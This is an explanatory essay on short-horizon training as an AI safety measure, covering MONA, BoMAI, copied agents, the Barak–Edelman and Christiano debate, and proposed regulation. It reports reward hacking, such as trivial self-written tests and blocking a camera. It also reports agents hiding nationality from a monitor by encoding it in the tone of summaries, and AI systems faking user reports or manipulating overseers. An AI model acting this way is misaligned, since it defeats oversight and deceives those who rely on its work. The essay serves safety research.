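An agent with a deadline takes on short projects more readily than an agent that discounts future payments, because it gives full weight to any payment that arrives in time. It refuses projects that run past the deadline, whatever they pay, whereas a large enough payment will tempt the discounting agent at any delay. But if a useful project takes 20 steps and a takeover takes eight, any deadline long enough for the project is also long enough for the takeover.

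The deadline also has to stay fixed. An agent that always looks ten steps ahead may accumulate influence without end, like the agent that always preferred to wait for the next, slightly larger prize.

Dividing an agent's work into separate episodes gives it a series of deadlines. If money, files or memories carry over between episodes, the agent's influence can still build up, even though it never plans for that. The agent also has no reason to leave anything for the next episode, so it may use up everything in the last few steps. A complete reset between episodes stops gains from carrying over, but it also prevents the agent from building on its earlier work.

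| Method | Accumulation that can still pay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower γ | Quick gains, and slow ones with a large enough prize | The agent neglects long projects and late damage |
| Fixed deadline | Anything the agent can gain and use in time | The agent ignores everything after the deadline |
| Episodes with a full reset | Gains that the agent uses in the same episode | Work cannot build on earlier work |
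| An overseer's approval of each step | Whatever the overseer considers useful | The overseer has to supply the foresight |

### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which relies on an overseer's approval. The Google DeepMind researchers wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They were most concerned with hacks that need several steps. These are harder to spot, partly because an early step can undermine the checks on a later one.

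Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The agent receives a reward of 1 for the tests, whether they are thorough or trivial. It then receives 6 for the program if the tests were thorough, but 10 if they were trivial, because any program passes trivial tests. Ordinary training adds up both rewards, so it reinforces writing trivial tests, which lead to a total of 11 rather than 7. If training counts only the immediate reward, both kinds of test receive 1, and the agent gains nothing by preparing an easy test for itself.

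Rewarding each step only for its immediate result is the same as setting γ to 0, and an agent trained this way would also skip the preparation that honest work requires. A builder who is paid only for walls raised today has no reason to dig foundations. MONA therefore adds a second reward for each step, based on the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. An overseer who understands why houses need foundations can reward the digging as it happens. The agent can then carry out long plans, but training reinforces only the steps whose value the overseer can see.

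Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent facing this reward has an incentive to control its current state, its immediate reward and the approval, but not any later state or reward. It may still have a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step. They also show that the method does not reduce performance if the approval is perfect. If the approval instead reflects how well a human expert would do from each state, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

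### The MONA experiments

In the coding experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. The researchers trained agents on 649 problems, kept another 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

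After about 500 training steps, the agents trained in the ordinary way were cheating heavily. Asked to sort a list, one agent wrote ten identical tests using an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Such agents earned high rewards but did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had kept back. The MONA agents earned less reward but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same scores, so the difference came from whether the program's reward counted towards the choice of tests.

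Another experiment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. Gemini summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. It was penalised for mentioning the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

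Ordinary training produced agents that scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. They conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. One, for example, described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationality on the applications, these agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and swapping the nationality made no difference to their scores.

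The penalty for mentioning nationality made little difference. In one run the researchers rewarded such mentions by mistake, and the agents still hid the information. The team's follow-up post, *MONA: Three Month Later* (April 2025), suggests that safety training had already taught the model to avoid the subject, so hiding nationality was easier to learn than stating it.

The language-model tasks had only two steps. To study longer plans, the researchers used a 4-by-4 grid on which an agent had up to 50 steps to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then collect the reward for two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the rates from the published data for neural networks trained on this task:

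| Training | Blocked the camera to cheat | Did the job as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with accurate approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that initially always cheated, and the agent stopped cheating. MONA can therefore undo cheating as well as steer an agent away from discovering how to cheat.

They then varied how many steps ahead the training looked, and longer horizons made cheating more common. When the overseer's approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but some horizons still allowed good work without cheating. The safe horizon grew when the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, because the cheat then took longer. In a real task, designers would not know how long the shortest harmful plan was and would have to guess cautiously.

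### Where the overseer's foresight comes from

MONA stops working if approval depends on the results of the agent's actions. In a version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the quality of the copy's decision as the approval. The training horizon was still one step, but the agents again learned to convey nationality through tone because the frozen copy responded to it.

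The safest approval comes from an overseer who asks whether a step would help them finish the task themselves. This is also the most restrictive, because the agent can use only plans that the overseer could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful a step would be if the agent continued, without seeing what the agent does next. Traders in a prediction market could look further ahead, but they might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then unknowingly reward the trick. If the overseer waits for the real outcome, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

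Developers would probably need software to give most of the approval, so Heath replaced the accurate approval in the grid task with simple trained classifiers. In the best run with calibrated classifiers, the agent never cheated, but it did the job as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. The runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations were run only once. It is unclear whether longer training would make these agents more useful or bring the cheating back.

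### What the method gives up

MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training, and some of the lost reward would have come from good ideas. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who did not understand the move would not have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore propose MONA for much more capable systems, whose harmful plans people might be unable to detect, and do not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

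The method also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the coding task, an agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers have to make each step small enough to judge and too small to do unacceptable damage. This might severely limit a very capable agent, since it could do such damage by sending one email or starting one program.

A longer horizon usually brings more reward, but not always. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose a path worth 91 units, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a path that ends at −91. For similar reasons, a short-sighted agent can carry out a multi-step hack without planning to, if the early steps also look good. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks.

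### Can approval reward power-seeking?

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that an overseer's approval can reward power-seeking. To train an agent that competes well with others, the overseer has to approve of actions based on how much they help reach valuable outcomes. Money, allies and control help reach most such outcomes, so the overseer will often approve of gathering them.

An agent can either earn 1 unit per step forever or spend ten steps gathering influence to double its later income. An overseer with a γ of 0.99 values working immediately at 100 units and gathering influence first at 181. If the overseer's approval reflects these values, the agent will gather influence first, even though its own training uses a γ of 0. It in effect takes on the overseer's patience. It may also need to reason about distant consequences to predict what the overseer will approve of.

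Defenders of approval reply that the overseer would disapprove if, for example, a berry-collecting agent started to take over the world to collect more berries. They also think small errors in approving individual steps are unlikely to make a catastrophe attractive, as small errors in a reward function can. Ngo answered that an overseer who notices unauthorised power-seeking could equally well penalise it through an ordinary reward.

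Ngo also described how an agent might manipulate its overseer over many steps. If the overseer looks at a whole run before rating it, actions that together make the final state look very good will all earn approval. MONA avoids this problem by requiring the overseer to judge each step without seeing its results, but it does not prevent the agent from making a single step look better than it is.

The experiments suggest that under MONA, training stops reinforcing preparations whose value the overseer cannot see. But Ngo's objection shows that MONA does not make an agent uninterested in influence. An overseer who wanted a company to dominate its market could still train an agent to help it do so.

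### An agent in a sealed room

A stricter design makes influence over the outside world useless to the agent. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent writes text on a screen, and the operator replies and gives it rewards. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps.

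BoMAI maximises its reward for the current episode only. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that reward, so taking over the world would not increase it. BoMAI may still have reason to seek influence inside the room. For example, it has a reason to keep the operator from leaving early, because leaving would end the episode and stop its rewards.

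Cohen and colleagues noticed a gap in this argument. The agent has to learn how its world works, and it might conclude that its real reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. It could then try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator has that number changed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent cannot learn from experience whether this idea is wrong.

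The proposed solution is to make the agent favour explanations that need little memory during an episode. Each additional unit of memory multiplies an explanation's initial weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, needing 20 more units cuts that weight to about a millionth. Tracking the outside world as well as the room should take more memory than tracking the room alone, so the agent should come to treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends.

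The agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often. The probability that the agent eventually has no reason to influence the outside world approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The agent's possible explanations include the true one. This requires so many explanations that no real computer could run the agent.
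- Any sufficiently accurate explanation that gives the agent an outside ambition uses more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence from game-playing programs, which tend to use more memory in larger environments, but no proof.
- No information leaves the room while the door is closed, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

The guarantee also establishes nothing definite about the agent's early life. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), gives only informal reasons to expect the agent to lose its outside ambitions before becoming dangerous.

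Even an unambitious BoMAI would try to convince its operator, whether or not its answers were correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking it in later episodes for the best argument against its earlier proposals. BoMAI could suit research questions that a person can discuss in a closed room, but not managing a company's computers or negotiating with suppliers, because the guarantee depends on cutting the agent off from them.

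### When a shorter horizon helps learning

Shortening the horizon can improve an agent's decisions when it has little data. Farquhar and colleagues cite 2016 work by Nan Jiang and others on using short planning horizons to prevent overfitting, in which an agent learns patterns that exist only in its training data.

Suppose two actions lead to the same long-run income, but one also pays an extra unit now. The agent estimates the later income from a few trials, and the difference between its two estimates has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05 units per step. With a γ of 0.9, that error adds up to about 0.45 units over the future, and the agent picks the wrong action about 1 percent of the time. With a γ of 0.99, the error adds up to about 5 units, much more than the extra unit, and the agent is wrong 42 percent of the time.

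A designer who cares about the distant future may therefore get better results by training with a lower γ. This advantage shrinks with more data. With 100 times as many trials, the typical error would fall to a tenth of its size, and the agent with a γ of 0.99 would be wrong only about 2 percent of the time. If the two actions did differ in the long run, the more patient agent would then choose better between them.

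Long tasks also give an agent less to learn from. Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that if each step might lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching any reward shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. With a 1 percent risk per step, an agent finishes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts.

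### Copies that prepare for one another

Limiting each agent's horizon may fail if many copies work one after another. For example, a company might use a new copy of a trading agent each day and reward it only for that day's profit. A copy earns 10 units if it doesn't prepare for the next day. It can instead spend 1 unit on preparation, which raises the next day's profit by 3 units.

If every copy prepares, each earns 12 units a day from the second day on. A copy that inherits yesterday's preparation and does none itself earns 13. So an agent that cares only about its own day and considers only what its actions cause has no reason to prepare. Its predecessor has already finished, so the agent keeps the inherited benefit whether or not it prepares.

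But the company probably cares about more than one day. If it tests two versions for 100 days each, the version that prepares earns 1,197 units and the other earns 1,000. The company would keep the first, thereby selecting an agent that builds up advantages for its successors. Krueger and colleagues found the same effect when they selected among learners that each had a γ of 0. An agent might also prepare because it expects its copies to reason as it does.

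The company could try to prevent this by using a different kind of agent each day, or by moving versions between trading positions, as Krueger and colleagues moved their learners. Either way, it would lose some of the profit that comes from planning ahead. A third option, resetting everything overnight, is hardly possible for a trader because the investments carry over.

### Building a more patient agent

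A short-horizon agent could also create an agent with a longer horizon if doing so serves its short-term goal, even though an exponential discounter has no reason to make itself more patient. Suppose an agent has one day to raise a company's income. Improving the website would bring in 4 units that day, while launching a trading program that pursues profit indefinitely would bring in 5. The agent launches the program because it ignores any harm the program might do next year.

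Here the short horizon is part of the problem. A patient agent with good goals would consider what the program might do later, and one with bad goals might avoid creating a rival, but the one-day agent has neither reason to hold back. Likewise, BoMAI would have no reason to leave out the design of an ambitious agent if the most convincing answer to an operator's question included it.

Designers could forbid an agent from training or launching other agents without permission. MONA would help if the overseer recognised what a new program was likely to do, but the agent might need only one step to launch it. A limit on an agent's horizon therefore has to cover the systems the agent creates as well as its own rewards.

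### Can short-horizon AI do most of the work?

Whether developers would accept such limits depends on how much useful work they would lose. Barak and Edelman think the loss would be small. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with software or a bridge design. Running a company for ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can be confident that a strategy is good until they have tried it.

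Barak and Edelman mainly argue that intelligence brings smaller gains at longer horizons. Sophisticated weather models easily beat simple rules for the next few days, but their advantage fades as small errors grow. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, where an elaborate plan depends on how many unpredictable people react. They also cite Swedish army tests of cognitive ability, in which the chief executives of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors scored about 1.2. On their view, an AI would be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

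Barak and Edelman therefore think the contest to worry about is between a long-term AI and people assisted by short-term AI systems. These systems would help people secure their computers, check other systems' work and test the consequences of a decision. A long-term AI would need a large advantage over people and their short-term systems combined to take control, and they doubt that it would have one.

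Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model and reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in games. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language-model agents, so the difficulty of learning from distant rewards has been less of an obstacle than the essay suggests. The argument about unpredictability is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the training method.

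### Christiano's reply

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that AI systems would probably do best at short, well-defined tasks, and that deliberately focusing on such tasks could postpone serious trouble. But he thought the Swedish figures showed very little, because chief executives also need experience and other abilities, and companies do not always choose the best candidate. He also doubted that people could rely on short-term AI systems for protection if those systems did not care about people either.

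His main objection was that developers might create long-term goals while trying to fix short-term cheating. Suppose a company judges an AI's code by what users report in the first hour. The AI might learn to hide faults or fake the reports. If the company discovers this weeks later and penalises it in further training, the AI may learn to stop tampering, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that people would eventually discover. In the second case, it would care about what people find out weeks later, although the company only wanted help with a short task.

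Selection could have the same result. If 95 percent of AI systems had short-term goals and tampered whenever it benefited them that day, while 5 percent had long-term goals and behaved well for the time being, penalties for tampering would favour the 5 percent. Christiano guessed that tampering had a 40 percent chance of becoming a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques. He gave about a 25 percent chance that AI systems would become a serious problem by performing well in training to protect long-term goals.

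In the discussion that followed, one participant expected companies to deal with tampering because it would hurt their profits, as dishonest accounting does. Another replied that a company could cheaply remove the visible problem without fixing its cause, and that the rest of society would bear most of the risk. Companies seem more likely to fix the cause when the damage comes soon and falls on them.

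### Would developers keep to a limit?

Even a small advantage from longer horizons could lead developers to abandon short ones. If training on long-term results helped as much as a 50 percent increase in computing power, almost everyone might use it. Developers could also accept a limit in principle but extend it each year as longer tasks became practical. It would be more useful to take a task of a given length and try to do it with systems trained over a shorter horizon. MONA is an attempt to do this.

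A law could take the decision away from individual companies. In 2024 Michael Cohen, who led the work on BoMAI, and Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed controls on "long-term planning agents" in the journal *Science*. They argued that safety tests would probably miss the danger, because a sufficiently capable agent could behave well during the test. They wanted governments to ban the building of such agents above a certain level of capability, and to control the resources needed to build them.

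Such a law would have to define long-term planning carefully. If it limited the length of training episodes, it would not cover an agent that learned from an overseer's approval of ten-year plans. A limit on how far ahead an agent can plan would cover many harmless systems, such as software that schedules railway construction.

Developers in 2026 increasingly want agents that can work on a project for days. Under a one-day limit, a five-day project would require four handovers, and each agent could use its handover notes to prepare for its successors. Someone could check the notes, but a long project might produce a great many.

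Approving each step would also take a lot of work. If each step lasted an hour, every training attempt at a five-day project would have 120 steps. Judging them at ten minutes each would take an overseer 20 hours, and training needs many attempts. Developers would have to automate most of the judging, which Heath's results suggest is hard to do without making the agent much less useful. A competitor that rewarded only the finished project would avoid this work.
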